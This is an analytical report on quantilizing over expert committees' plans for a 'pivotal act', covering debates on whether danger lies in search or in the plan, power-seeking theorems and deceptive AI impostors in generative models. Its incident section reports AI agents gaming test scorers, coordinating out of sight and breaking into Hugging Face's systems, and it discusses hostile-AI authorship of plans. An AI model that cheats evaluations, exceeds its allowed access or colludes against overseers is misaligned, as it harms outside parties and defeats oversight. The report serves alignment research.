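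If he is right, decisive plans are almost absent from any human-like distribution. Suppose a decisive plan requires five ideas, and a committee has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of finding each. Then d is 1 in 10^20. Even if the generator wrote a billion plans per second, the operators would wait about 3,000 years, on average, for the first decisive one. The guarantee would be useful only if catastrophic plans were even rarer, which is hard to believe of any group of human planners.

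Yudkowsky also sets a high standard for success. He says that even if every powerful actor held back, this would only postpone the danger unless hardware and software progress both stopped completely worldwide. By that standard, a scheme that verified every large training run might not be decisive, because better algorithms could eventually make small runs dangerous too. *pivotal acts means something specific* likewise objects that people stretch the term to cover things that delay advanced AI for a few years or decades. The value of d thus depends partly on the definition, since far more committee plans would delay the danger by ten years than would end it.

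His argument that nobody could do it now doesn't show that d is as small as one in 10^20. Governments have tried very few plans for controlling AI, so even if one expert plan in a thousand would work, they could easily not have tried one that does. The point about opponents is more persuasive. Countries that want to hide a training run will study the inspection scheme and look for gaps, so a plan that would work against passive targets may fail against them.

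On the other side, Carey hoped that a modest improvement on human planners would be enough for some pivotal task, but he did not name one. Christiano questions whether a single decisive act is needed. He expects that aligned AI systems could shorten the dangerous period by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the risks convincingly, and taking the opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively. He also expects AI to become useful for generating ideas and finding problems in them well before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. In a discussion with Yudkowsky, Ngo is optimistic for a similar reason, that AIs will at some point be doing most of the work. Yudkowsky replies that people who expect alignment to be fairly easy usually overlook why one step of their procedure won't work.

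Yudkowsky also argues that nobody can train an AI for a decisive act by letting it fail a million times. Christiano answers that early systems will probably train on smaller tasks with quick feedback and then combine these abilities in large collaborative projects. If he is right, each contribution to a decisive result can look quite ordinary, and a human-like distribution could contain many such contributions.

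Andrew Critch, who also opposes planning for a single act, disputes the idea that a laboratory must have enough power to do everything itself. His *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) discusses plans in which the first laboratory with advanced AI forcibly shuts down all the others. He says such a laboratory will probably develop surprising capabilities earlier on, and can show them to neutral but influential outsiders, who can then help to bring in regulation. A commenter named John replied that the world has not banned gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous, even though there is no lack of regulatory ideas or frightening demonstrations. He thinks a unilateral act is several orders of magnitude more likely to succeed, even after allowing for the hostility that planning one would provoke. Someone else pointed out that a laboratory that destroyed the world's GPUs would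 make an enemy of every government, and that they would then rebuild the factories.

John's objection shows that d is ambiguous. It could count every plan that would settle the problem if people carried it out, or only the plans that the operators could actually get carried out, given how everyone else would react. A committee could easily write "every government admits inspectors and hides nothing", which would settle verification if governments did it, but writing it down won't make them comply. A useful d must therefore include only plans the operators could get carried out, and it could be much lower than experts would guess from reading the plans. If the main obstacle is that governments refuse to cooperate, choosing among more plans will help only to the extent that governments are more likely to accept some of them than others.

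Vague plans cause a related difficulty. Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* describes an "AI immune system" in which the whole internet becomes far more secure and a network of electromagnetic-pulse emitters disables hardware that seems to be running rogue AI. In the comments, Yudkowsky asks what "way more secure" means, who would control the emitters, and what would happen to countries that refused to let anyone monitor their computers. He argues that nobody can tell whether a proposal is less frightening than burning GPUs until somebody makes it less vague. A scorer could similarly call a verification plan decisive because the plan leaves out the step at which it would fail.

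Vanessa Kosoy, in *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, takes a position between the two. She prefers the term "AI defense system" to "pivotal act" because it leaves open what form the defence would take, but she stresses that the system would still need an aligned AI capable enough to serve in it. A committee might therefore be able to write the plan but not to build the main tool it calls for, and quantilizing over plans would not help build it.

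If Christiano and Critch are right, d matters less, because plans can have value without being decisive. Every improvement would then be worth something to the operators, and an intermediate q could again be the best choice. They might adopt a hundred modest plans, each drawn at q = 0.1, instead of one decisive plan. With c at 1 in 100,000, the total risk could still reach 1 per cent, the same as for one draw at q = 0.001. However, modest plans probably have a lower c, since a better register of chips has fewer ways to cause a war, and the operators could stop after any of them. I think the gradual route is the safer use of a quantilizer if there is time for it, but Yudkowsky expects only months or a few years between the first group's success and the next group's.

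For a single decisive plan, quantilizing is useful only within a certain range of d. Decisive plans must be rare enough that the committees haven't already found one, common enough to turn up among the samples the operators can draw, and much more common than catastrophic plans. The debate gives no strong reason to think d falls in that range.

### Building a plan in stages

Operators can reach rarer plans by building them in stages. Suppose they divide the verification plan into a treaty, a chip register, an inspectorate, penalties and an emergency procedure, and quantilize each at q = 0.1. The ratios multiply, as they did with three stages, so a particular combination of the five parts can become 100,000 times more likely. Quantilizing the whole plan once at the same q can make it at most 10 times more likely.

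Selecting in stages also requires less scoring. The operators could approximate each of the five stages by scoring ten options, or fifty in all, while selecting as strongly among complete plans would require scoring about 100,000 of them. If a decisive plan needs the right choice at all five stages, and committees make each right choice a tenth of the time, then d is only 1 in 100,000. A good scorer could still find the plan with those fifty options. The danger is that the same arithmetic can apply to catastrophic plans.

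Whether it does depends on how the harm arises. In the favourable case, each stage's own risk is small *after every history*, meaning whatever the earlier stages chose. Suppose that, after every history, the committees' choice at each stage has at most a 1 in 500,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Over five stages, their risk is at most 1 in 100,000. Quantilizing raises the limit at each stage to 1 in 50,000. That limit holds whichever earlier choices the scorer favoured, so the operators can add up the five risks to get a total of at most 1 in 10,000. This is ten times the committees' limit, just as for a single draw of the whole plan.

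In the unfavourable case, the harm comes from a combination of choices. Suppose each of these five choices is made by one committee in ten: writing a treaty that no country can leave, creating a register of every chip's location, putting a single director in charge of all inspections, letting the inspectorate switch off chips remotely, and allowing the director to act without a vote in an emergency. Each choice makes verification more efficient, but together they give one person control of the world's computing. If the committees make these choices independently, the combination appears once in 100,000 plans, so the committees' risk is the same as in the favourable case. But if the scorer ranks each choice highest at its stage, the staged quantilizer selects all five every time. Drawing the whole plan at once with q = 0.1 would select the combination at most once in 10,000 draws.

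The risks don't add here because the condition about histories fails. Once a plan has the first four features, a committee has a one in ten chance of adding the fifth and completing the disaster, rather than one in 500,000. Staged selection can make partial plans common even when committees would almost never produce them, so to use the additive bound, the operators must examine the worst partial plans, including these rare ones.

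The generator should also have the earlier choices as input when it writes the next stage. Real committees that gave one director so much power might be careful to require a vote in emergencies. If only one in a thousand of them would omit the vote, quantilizing at q = 0.1 can raise that to at most one in a hundred. A generator that wrote the emergency procedure without the earlier choices as input would lose this protection.

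For a decision process that goes on for years, the operators can quantilize over policies, which are rules that specify what to do in every situation. The model is a Markov decision process, in which the next state of the world depends only on the present state and the action taken. Each state has a score and a hidden harm, and both add up over time. The operators limit the ratio of the time the new policy spends in any state to the time a trusted reference policy would spend there, instead of limiting the probability of each plan. Let M be the largest such ratio, and let η be the largest average hidden harm that the reference policy could be doing. The guaranteed value of the new policy is then its average score minus η × M.

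For example, if inspectors' usual conduct earns an average score of 50 and η is 0.5, that conduct guarantees 49.5. A new policy that scores 60 and spends up to ten times as long in some states guarantees 60 − 5, or 55, so it is better. If the inspectors' usual conduct leads to an armed stand-off in one year out of a thousand, the new policy can lead to one in at most one year out of a hundred. This limit holds even if the new policy makes a particular sequence of decisions over many years vastly more likely. A computer can find the best policy of this kind in polynomial time, so the safeguard doesn't make planning fundamentally harder.

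The limit works because each state has its own harm and these harms add up. It would miss the five features that are harmful only together, unless the state description recorded which of them were already in place. The operators can include that information, but if they include the complete history, they limit the probability of every possible sequence, much as a single draw of the whole plan does, and have much less freedom to select.

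The outcome also depends on how the scorer evaluates each stage. A scorer with great foresight could rate every option by how much it contributes to some distant result. The quantilizer might then take five or fifty steps, none of them very unusual, and still reach that result. Alternatively, people could judge each stage by what it has produced so far. For example, a chess assistant could look a few moves ahead for a position that the player considers good but would need luck to reach alone. If it did this throughout the game, the player would do much better than usual, though not as well as a program that only tried to win.

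This second method doesn't give the assistant a long-term goal to pursue. But it depends heavily on the player's judgement of positions, and a half-finished treaty is harder to judge. In the five-feature example, reviewers who judged each partial plan might notice the director's growing power at the third or fourth stage, or they might see only an increasingly efficient inspectorate.

### Selection by the person in charge

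People also add selection when they choose among a quantilizer's proposals. Suppose a minister asks for ten plans, each drawn independently at q = 0.1, and adopts the one she likes best. Her choice works like best-of-N with N = 10, so it can multiply the quantilizer's ratio of 10 by up to 10, giving an overall ratio as high as 100, the same as for one draw at q = 0.01.

The minister may still be worth including. In the worst case she likes exactly the plans that are dangerous, but her blind spots may differ from the scorer's, in which case a catastrophic plan would need both a high score and her approval. Some of the selection that a decisive plan requires could then come from her instead of from a smaller q. If d is 1 in 1,000, the operators could set q at 0.01 and let her pick from ten plans. The highest possible ratio is still 1,000, but only a factor of 100 comes from the scorer. She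 could instead mark the three plans she finds acceptable and choose among them at random, which would reduce the factor she adds from 10 to about 3.3.

The selection is easiest to overlook when it happens over several meetings. If the minister picks one plan out of ten, asks for ten variations on it, picks again, and continues until she has done five rounds, her choices alone can reach a ratio of 100,000. An official who sees only the final draft, with a note that it came from a quantilizer at q = 0.1, would think the limit was 10. To know the real limit, the operators need a record of how many plans people saw in every round and how they chose among them.

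## Is the danger in the search or in the plan it finds?

If q equals d and the scorer ranks decisive plans first, a quantilizer returns a random decisive plan. How much safety softer selection can offer therefore depends on why such a plan would be dangerous.

Searching through a very large number of plans can be dangerous because it favours those that exploit the scorer's mistakes or mislead their readers. A larger q reduces this effect. But a plan can also be dangerous because of what it takes to succeed. Suppose verifying every large training run requires controlling the world's supply of chips. Then any plan that achieves this verification gives someone that control, even if a committee wrote the plan in good faith and nobody scored it.

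Suppose that 2 per cent of the committees' decisive plans are catastrophic, but that the highest-scoring plan out of a billion has a 30 per cent chance of being catastrophic. Selection has added 28 percentage points of risk, and softening it could remove most of them. If instead 29 per cent of the committees' decisive plans were catastrophic, softening could remove only one point, and operators who insisted on a decisive plan would have to accept the remaining 29 per cent risk.

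*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) retells a story by Marvin Minsky in which an AI meant to prove a mathematical conjecture turns the whole Earth into computers, because this gives it the best chance of finding a proof. The danger here comes almost entirely from selection. Turner stresses that the AI has no ill will and is only performing a powerful search for a formal objective. Mathematicians routinely prove conjectures without such methods, so a quantilizer over their research plans would almost never choose to convert the Earth.

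### Bensinger's random plan

Rob Bensinger of MIRI argues in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) that the danger is in the plan. He uses the example of fast whole-brain emulation, which means running a copy of a human brain as software at high speed. He defines a plan as any sequence of actions, including thoughts and written text, that pushes the world towards a state that is hard enough to reach.

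Bensinger considers a plan drawn at random from all the plans that could be written in any existing formal language, weighted by length. We know only that carrying it out would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal, such as inventing fast whole-brain emulation. Bensinger claims that pressing a button to carry out this plan would very probably kill everyone, for three reasons.

1. Inventing fast emulation is so hard that success usually requires a lot of new knowledge and technology, enough to do many other dangerous things.
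2. A plan is more likely to succeed if it also gathers as many resources as possible and removes potential threats. Such steps are called convergent instrumental strategies, because they help with almost any goal.
3. Human bodies are resources, and so are the food, water, air and sunlight that people need. People are also potential threats, because they could build a rival AI that carries out a different plan.

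Bensinger concludes that the danger lies in the task and the cognitive work it requires. He thinks it is a mistake to blame something murky about "agents" or self-awareness. He allows that some successful plans would be harmless but expects the vast majority to be lethal.

His thought experiment is equivalent to running a quantilizer with a perfect scorer and q equal to d on an unusual base distribution. If its conclusion held for every base distribution, quantilizing could never make a decisive plan safe.

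However, the base distribution matters a lot. Critics have pointed out that any way of producing plans can be described as a random draw under some weighting, so the argument needs a reason to expect a weighting that favors lethal plans. Bensinger doesn't give a formula, but by the usual convention each extra bit of length halves a plan's weight. A complete blueprint for whole-brain emulation would be extremely long. A program that builds a powerful AI and sets it to work on the problem might be much shorter. If it were only 1,000 bits shorter, about 125 characters of text, it would have roughly 10^301 times the blueprint's weight.

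Under this convention, most of the successful plans would probably be short programs that start a search. They could be lethal for the same reason as Minsky's mathematician, because an unconstrained search would take whatever resources helped it. The thought experiment removes the search that picks the plan, but it may leave one inside the plan. Committees favour short plans much less strongly. They can still propose handing the problem to a powerful AI, but they can also write the long blueprint.

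### Applying the argument to committees' plans

Whether the conclusion carries over to the committees depends on the catastrophic share c among all their plans and on how much more often catastrophic plans are decisive than other plans are. Suppose c is 1 in 10,000. If catastrophic plans are 100 times as likely as others to be decisive, about 1 per cent of decisive plans are catastrophic. If they are 10,000 times as likely, about half are.

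Bensinger's point about capabilities carries over best. A machine that can run fast emulations is just as powerful if diplomats planned it, and an inspectorate that can see every large training run has much of what it would need to control those runs. But having a dangerous capability is different from using it. A committee would normally also specify who may use the capability and who can stop them, while nothing would lead a random program to include such limits.

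The point about resources partly carries over. Expert committees ask for budgets, staff and allies, and they plan for opposition. They rarely ask for everything they could get, because their members want other things too and have to persuade people who would object. But these limits may be part of why ordinary plans aren't decisive. If a verification scheme works only when no country can refuse inspectors, the committees' decisive plans will mostly be ones that override refusals, even if few of their other plans do.

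The argument that people's bodies and air are useful raw material hardly applies to plans written by committees. Committee members and everyone they know need air, so they wouldn't write a plan that uses up the atmosphere, though they might start a war by mistake or help a dictator to power. A catastrophe caused by a committee's plan would therefore more often take a familiar form, and other people might recognize it in time to object.

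Bensinger anticipates the objection that human plans seem fairly safe. He says it is tempting to view strong plans "through a human lens" because most of the impressive plans we know come from people. People's values, thinking styles and capabilities overlap hugely, whereas AI systems are drawn from new distributions. In a note, he attributes our optimism about real plans to their weakness, the planners' human psychology, or both.

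If human plans are harmless because they are weak, a quantilizer loses that protection when it selects among decisive plans, which are strong by definition. If they are harmless because people wrote them, it should keep much of the protection. Bensinger doesn't say how much each reason contributes.

He leaves room for a safe method, which he says would need machinery that draws from a much narrower space of plans, still powerful enough to succeed in at least one task that saves the world but far less dangerous than plans in general. This describes well what a quantilizer over expert plans is supposed to do. He doubts that current methods would produce such machinery, even by training on human writing, because a system can model people without being like them. That doubt is about whether a model's plans are really human-like, whereas his thought experiment is about what a plan must do to succeed.

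Critics also question how strongly selecting for success favours lethal plans. Even if seizing resources helps a plan succeed, lethal plans dominate only if that advantage outweighs their initial rarity. Another reply is that evolution and learning are search processes, and together they produced human planners, whose plans don't look like random ones. Other search processes might also produce plans that are not random in the relevant sense.

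### The case for blaming the search

People have carried out ambitious projects without causing a catastrophe. They eradicated smallpox, landed on the Moon and phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Each project needed a lot of money and organization, and the phase-out also needed almost every government to cooperate. None became an attempt to control as many resources as possible, although more resources would have made success a little more likely.

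On this view, much of the feared harm comes from relentlessly pursuing a higher chance of success. A planner that does this will always take another precaution or acquire another resource, whereas a committee stops once a plan seems good enough, and its members share most of the values of the people the plan would affect. If a decisive plan can be made from steps that committees would approve, then sampling it from the plans committees would produce, without optimizing further, should avoid most of the danger.

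The record of past projects only partly supports this. The Manhattan Project also succeeded, but it gave governments the means to destroy cities, which fits Bensinger's argument about capabilities. None of these projects was as hard as fast whole-brain emulation. They show that people can be trusted with plans of a certain strength, but Bensinger would reply that decisive plans are stronger.

In conversations with Yudkowsky in September 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested that people want to take over the world mainly because it resembles things they evolved to do, such as taking over a tribe, though he agreed that this isn't the only reason. He argued that because evolution has done very little to optimize human brains for science, an AI as good as Einstein at science should be much easier to build than one as good as Einstein at taking over the world, and people could ask it questions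 fairly safely. He also imagined a system that is excellent at experiments lasting a few hours or days but loses track of what it is doing after a week or a month.

*Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* starts from the observation that AI systems have solved several "grand challenges", including chess, with far less generality than people expected them to need. If strategic planning turns out to be similar, a system might write a decisive plan without the broad abilities that would make it dangerous.

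However, Ngo's explanation partly counts against quantilizing over human-like plans. If evolution gave people a taste for power, imitating people brings that taste into the base distribution. A committee member who wants to run the inspectorate may propose a strong director for reasons largely unrelated to verification. The proposal may then score well because a strong director is efficient.

Yudkowsky replied that Ngo underestimates how much these abilities have in common. He argued by analogy that a system that learns to drive red cars will also be able to drive blue ones, whether or not its designers want that. In his view, scientific research and taking over the world both depend on searching for actions that lead to a chosen result. He sees the same structure in people, who can still find food when put in very different surroundings.

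He conceded that a system about as clever as a "village idiot", trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, though he was more worried about one at Einstein's level. He also said that if a machine-checkable proof of some theorem could save the world, he would immediately make finding it the main line of research, because a fairly shallow system might succeed. He still thinks that a system weak enough to be safe would be too weak for a decisive act.

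Yudkowsky thinks much of the danger arises inside the mind that works out the plan, because solving certain problems makes dangerous strategies easy to find. A quantilizer softens only the final choice among finished plans. If the generator imitates committees accurately, the thinking behind each plan is no more dangerous than a committee's. But if writing the plan at all requires the generator to search much harder than a committee would, drawing at random from the top hundred plans does not soften that search.

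Ngo also suggested that an AI could have something like obedience as its goal. Yudkowsky replied that reality is complicated, so even a simple result may need very complicated behaviour. A written plan that achieved what a capable planner achieves would need an unmanageable number of rules of the form "if you observe this, do that".

A verification plan is also a text written in advance. To hold up against countries that look for gaps in it, the plan must either cover an enormous number of cases or put somebody in charge who can work out new responses as events unfold. A decisive plan of readable length will probably put somebody in charge, and an authority with enough discretion to defeat every attempt at evasion is dangerous whoever designed it. Of the arguments that the danger lies in the plan, this one seems to apply most directly to committees, because it works even if nobody is searching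 for the highest score. The argument depends on the task being hard enough to need such an authority, which people who expect governments to comply willingly would deny.

### Power-seeking without maximization

A mathematical result seems to show that quantilizers seek power as well. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate it with the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him, and if he goes right, he can get either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign three different scores to these outcomes. In four of them a fruit has the highest score, so a maximizer usually keeps Pac-Man alive, because survival leaves more outcomes open. The paper counts keeping options open like this as seeking power.

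The same tendency holds for many other rules, including rules that minimize the score, accept any option above a threshold, or take the best of several random draws. For quantilizers, the theorem has these conditions:

- There is a finite set of options, each of which leads to an outcome or to a lottery over outcomes.
- The base distribution is uniform over these options.
- The larger group of options contains n copies of the smaller one. This means that the smaller group can be swapped with each of n parts of the larger group without disturbing the other parts or changing the set of options as a whole.
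- "Most" refers to rearranged scores. Take any list of scores and consider every way of assigning the same numbers to the outcomes. The assignments that make the quantilizer favour the larger group are at least n times as numerous as those that make it favour the smaller group.

Suppose that a verification effort could end in 100 ways. In 10 of them the inspectorate has modest powers, and in the other 90 it controls the world's computing. The larger group contains nine copies of the smaller, so for any q, the assignments of scores that favour control outnumber the others by at least nine to one. Averaged over all the assignments, the quantilizer ends in control 90 per cent of the time whether q is 0.01 or 1. It ignores the scores entirely when q is 1, so the tendency must come from the base distribution, which gives 90 per cent of its probability to control, rather than from selection.

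A human-like base distribution doesn't have to do this. Suppose the committees' plans end in control only 5 per cent of the time, although there are still 90 ways for it to happen. Plain imitation then has the same 5 per cent rate, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 ends in control at most 50 per cent of the time. A maximizer ignores the base probabilities and still ends in control in 90 per cent of the assignments. Softening makes a large difference here, which it couldn't with a uniform base distribution.

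Turner and Tadepalli therefore don't show that a quantilizer over expert plans would usually seek power. Operators also wouldn't assign scores at random. They could give low scores to plans that concentrate power, if the scorer could recognize them. Turner and Tadepalli also note that their results are less worrying when changing the goal changes only which action a system chooses and not the final outcome. This may apply to a plan generator, which chooses between texts whose outcomes are uncertain.

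The theorem supports part of Bensinger's case. If power-seeking outcomes make up most of a base distribution, a system can reach them without much ambition or hard optimization. Both his length-weighted plans and the theorem's uniform ones are flawed as models of committees because they don't reflect what people would be willing to write.

### Agents that attacked a scorer's surroundings

A clear example of harm from strong search came in 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted several days, and the agents organized it through an unauthorized shared message board. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated at OpenAI's invitation, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the agents' coordination.

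According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), about 1,200 agents worked together to cheat on cybersecurity tests, some of which were impossible to solve. They found cheats and tried to get an automated evaluation system to accept them. They divided up the research into how to exploit that system, and the attack on Hugging Face became part of that research.

The impossible problems make the Goodhart effect easy to see. Because they have no real solutions, only answers that fool the scorer can score well, however hard the search. Similarly, if operators quantilized over a base distribution with no decisive plans, the top fraction would contain only plans that looked decisive but weren't.

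These agents were not quantilizers, and passing a test would not have solved any large strategic problem. The case is evidence that strong search can produce harmful methods even for a modest goal. People who take a difficult exam very rarely break into another company to find out how it is marked. If the agents had chosen their overall strategies by quantilizing over a human-like distribution with q = 0.01, such break-ins could have been at most 100 times as common as among people, and would probably still have been rare.

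Bensinger could fairly point out that the agents gained access to outside systems because doing so served their goal, which is what he expects of plans in general. But the incident can't show whether a decisive plan needs such steps, because the test could be taken honestly without attacking Hugging Face. Some details are also uncertain. Mother Jones reports that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the hacks, and weren't confident they would have noticed if its analysis had been deceptive.

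### The rate that would separate the two views

One could test which view is right about human-like plans by sampling decisive plans from the base distribution, without favouring high-scoring ones, and counting how many would be catastrophic. If the danger comes mainly from selection, this rate should be low, and it should rise when the highest-scoring plans are selected from the same set. If the danger comes mainly from what success requires, the rate should be high even before selection, and higher for harder goals.

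Testing a fairly small number of plans could rule out the most pessimistic answers. If half of all decisive plans were catastrophic, five drawn at random would all be harmless only about 3 per cent of the time. Showing with similar confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent would take about 300 plans with no catastrophes. The first standard is closer to the one Yudkowsky sets in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, where he says he would accept an AI that carried out a pivotal task with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He adds that anyone who managed this could probably get the chance below 5 per cent with only slightly more effort.

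This would be hard in practice because experts would have to judge on paper which plans would work and which would end badly, and a plan that misled the people who wrote it could mislead the experts too. Past projects can partly substitute for these judgments. If ambitious projects have gone badly wrong more often as their goals became harder, that would support Bensinger, while a flat rate would support his critics. But even the hardest of those projects fell short of what a decisive plan must do. If Yudkowsky is right that people today cannot devise such plans, the committees may not have written even the five needed to begin.

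## Which plans should the sampling start from?

A quantilizer's chance of success depends on the decisive share d, and its risk depends on the catastrophic share c. Both are properties of the base distribution. This report has so far assumed that the base distribution comes from a generator that imitates expert committees accurately, but operators would have to build that generator or find a substitute. The table compares the main candidates. Its entries are judgments, because nobody has measured either share for any of them.

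| Starting point | Decisive share | Catastrophic share | Drawing thousands of plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human plans | Tiny for a new problem | Clearly above zero | Limited by what archives hold |
| New plans by an expert panel | Unknown | Unknown, though people can question the experts | Very expensive |
| A model trained to imitate the panel | Close to the panel's, if it imitates well | The panel's, plus the model's errors | Cheap |
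| A general language model prompted to play experts | Depends on the prompt | May include plans in the manner of a hostile AI | Cheap |
| All texts, weighted by simplicity | Almost zero | Disputed, perhaps very high among decisive plans | Impossible to do exactly |

### Archives, panels and random programs

Archives have the advantage that historians know the outcomes of many of the plans. They also show that human plans can be very harmful. American and British intelligence officers planned the 1953 coup against Iran's prime minister. In 1958 China's leaders adopted the Great Leap Forward, a plan for rapid industrialization that led to a famine in which tens of millions died. In the same year, American nuclear scientists proposed blasting a harbour in Alaska with hydrogen bombs, but nobody carried out the plan. Many of these planners were capable people working on problems they thought important,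 much like the members of an expert committee.

Operators could delete the archived plans that ended badly, but a dangerous plan that nobody tried, or that succeeded by luck, would remain. The archive would also contain few plans for verifying AI training, because few people have written any. Operators could adapt old arms-control plans, but an adapted plan is no longer a draw from the archive, so the cost bound wouldn't cover it. Drawing more samples doesn't help either, because it adds no new plans to the archive.

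A panel of experts could write new plans for this problem, and the operators could choose people they trust. But if a committee of six needs two weeks per plan, a thousand plans would take about 250 person-years. For a war game in *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 national-security experts, who formed only 48 teams. If each team wrote one plan, operators would probably find a decisive one only if d were at least a few per cent. Even if none of the 48 plans were catastrophic, c could still be as high as 6 per cent.

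The last candidate in the table comes from Bensinger's random-plan argument. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard version, in which the probability of a text is the chance that a computer running random bits would print it. No computer can calculate these probabilities exactly, but the idea still matters because neural networks may also favour short programs, as the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever has argued. If so, a model that has never seen how experts handle a situation may fill the gap with something simple.

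### One plan from a model, or a thousand

A language model can write a thousand plans quickly. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn starts by training a model on human text and prompting it to write as a good person who wants to accomplish some task. The model might instead write as someone who believes they are good but isn't.

A single sample gives a plan no more powerful than one from a random good person. Jermyn thinks such a plan is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve problems in quantum chemistry, since both are rare in the base distribution. The operator can instead ask for an extremely capable person, which raises the output to top human performance but adds some risk. For example, the model might write as a biologist whose very beneficial invention also makes engineered pandemics more likely. Jermyn regards this as the ordinary danger of giving people more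 ability.

If the operator draws many samples and keeps the best, the result can come from a much less likely character. That character might be a biologist more capable than anyone alive, a real biologist having the best insight of her life, or a deceptive AI posing as a human biologist. The score depends only on the plan, and the deceptive AI's plan may score highest.

How much this matters depends on how common impostors are compared with people who could write an equally good plan. Suppose the model writes as an impostor once in 100,000 plans and writes a decisive plan as a human expert once in a million. If the scorer puts both kinds at the top, ten of every eleven top plans come from impostors. Raising q doesn't change this ratio.

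Jermyn concludes that a quantilizer has little advantage over the model it samples from, because it becomes more dangerous to the extent that it becomes more powerful. He also thinks the method wastes computing power, because a thousand samples give only about ten bits of selection and the same resources might achieve more if used to train a bigger model for longer.

One commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems not built on a generative model, rather than safer than the generative model itself. This is a fair correction, but the commenter limited it to cases where the training distribution is safe and the task needs little filtering, and a decisive plan probably needs a lot. The commenter was more worried about an unsafe training distribution than about the statistical trade-off, and thought that training a second model on the filtered outputs might reduce the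 downside of filtering.

Another commenter suggested raising the standard gradually. Operators would ask only for the research of a pretty good biologist and keep training the model on its own outputs, so that what it produced as "pretty good" research improved over time. Jermyn agreed that gradual improvement might avoid a sudden switch from human-like to machine-like authors. He didn't find this very comforting, because there could be a continuous path from an average human to a very dangerous model.

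### Guessing who wrote a very good plan

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) explains how the impostor could become the most likely author. The paper treats a language model as a predictor that infers what sort of world would have produced its input text. An exceptionally strong chess game would have been evidence of a brilliant human player in 1990, but of a computer by 2022. Similarly, the better a plan is, the stronger the evidence that an AI wrote it. In one of the paper's tests, GPT-3.5, a 2022 OpenAI model, wrote an article about the future of AI that ended by naming "an AI writer" as its author.

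For example, suppose the model gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a hostile superintelligence already existing and planting brilliant plans for people to find, and 1 in 100,000 to humans writing a verification plan as good as the one the prompt describes. By these estimates, if such a plan exists, the superintelligence is about 99 per cent likely to have written it, so the model will write what it predicts the superintelligence would write. The result can be dangerous even if the superintelligence isn't real and the model is much less clever than the character it plays. Hubinger and colleagues compare the model to a human researcher who tries hard to do exactly what a malign superintelligence would do, and it would be very unwise to trust that person's advice.

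A quantilizer can limit this effect if the prompt asks only for an ordinary committee plan. If 1 in 1,000 of those plans has a hostile author, a draw at q = 0.01 picks such a plan at most 10 per cent of the time. But this bound covers only the plan that people carry out, and someone or something has to read every plan to score it. If each plan independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming from a deceptive AI, operators should expect to meet one about once in every thousand plans, whatever q is. Hubinger and colleagues mostly assume that reading such a text is always fatal. That is probably too pessimistic for a model of roughly human ability, but a misleading plan could still influence the scorer.

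Building a plan in stages could make the problem worse. If operators paste a finished treaty and chip register into the prompt and ask for the next part, the prompt will contain a lot of good work that was produced very quickly. Hubinger and colleagues warn that feeding outputs back in makes the prompt less and less plausible as the work of people. The proposal to keep training a model on its own outputs has the same weakness, because the training data would contain more and more AI-written text.

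They discuss several remedies. Developers could remove AI-written text from the training data, but they might miss some, and a hostile AI could also get people to write what it wants. Operators could describe a world in which a disaster has destroyed the chip factories, making other powerful AIs unlikely. This would work better for research on many other topics than for a plan to verify AI training, since people in that world would have much less training to verify.

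The simplest remedy is to ask for less. Hubinger and colleagues think careful prompting might safely reach what any conceivable group of humans could do, but no more. They suggest trying increasingly demanding prompts and stopping when the results no longer improve. Another method uses a decision transformer, a model that predicts the reward an output will get before writing it. Operators can then ask for a particular level of reward, which makes the model work much like a quantilizer. They lose the protection of a quantilizer if they ask for a reward far above any in the training data.

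Hubinger and colleagues think that asking directly for a plan that removes the danger from AI probably saves too little time to justify the extra risk of getting a hostile AI's answer. More modest requests could still be worthwhile, because the imagined experts only have to work out what to do, while the operators carry it out.

### Would a faithful imitator be safe?

Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced imitator of humans would probably not cause human extinction. No human has gained total control over humanity, and very few people who did would then accept everyone's death. An imitator that took control and accepted everyone's death would be easy to tell from a person. Since an advanced imitator should be good at imitating, they think anyone who predicts extinction needs a very careful argument. They examine six such arguments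 and reject them all.

One of these involves fiction. A model might treat its own recent output as the start of a story about a superintelligent AI, then continue the story by taking over the world. Cohen and Hutter reply that a human author of such a story doesn't know how to take over the real world, so the model would only describe a takeover inside the story. By this reasoning, an impostor in Jermyn's example would be no more cunning than a person's idea of a cunning AI. A clever person could still fool a committee, but that is a much smaller danger. The reply is weaker if the model has learned from texts that real AI systems wrote.

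Another argument is that an imitator might learn "achieve this goal as well as possible" instead of "achieve it as a human would", because the first rule is simpler. Cohen and Hutter answer that the learned rule has to fit all the imitator's data, and no human has ever pursued a goal by first taking over the world to make sure of it. Even very thorough human work is easy to distinguish from such a takeover.

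Paul Christiano argues that intelligent beings elsewhere might broadcast data that matched human behaviour, hoping that a predictor would come to rely on them. They could then insert well-timed mistakes to gain influence over our world. Cohen and Hutter reply that these beings would have to draw their broadcasts from some range of possible worlds. An explanation in which the data comes directly from that range is simpler, so a good predictor should prefer it to one that includes the beings. Cohen and Hutter also note that Christiano considers his argument only possibly correct for the systems people will build.

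Bensinger, writing for MIRI, doubts that training on human behaviour produces human-like minds, because a system can model something, such as clouds, without resembling it. If an imitator could invent whole-brain emulation, he would expect its internal workings to look like a complex and alien optimization process that happens to be good at imitation. But he admits that neither his random plans nor a civilization of brilliant humans is a particularly good approximation of real machine-learning systems.

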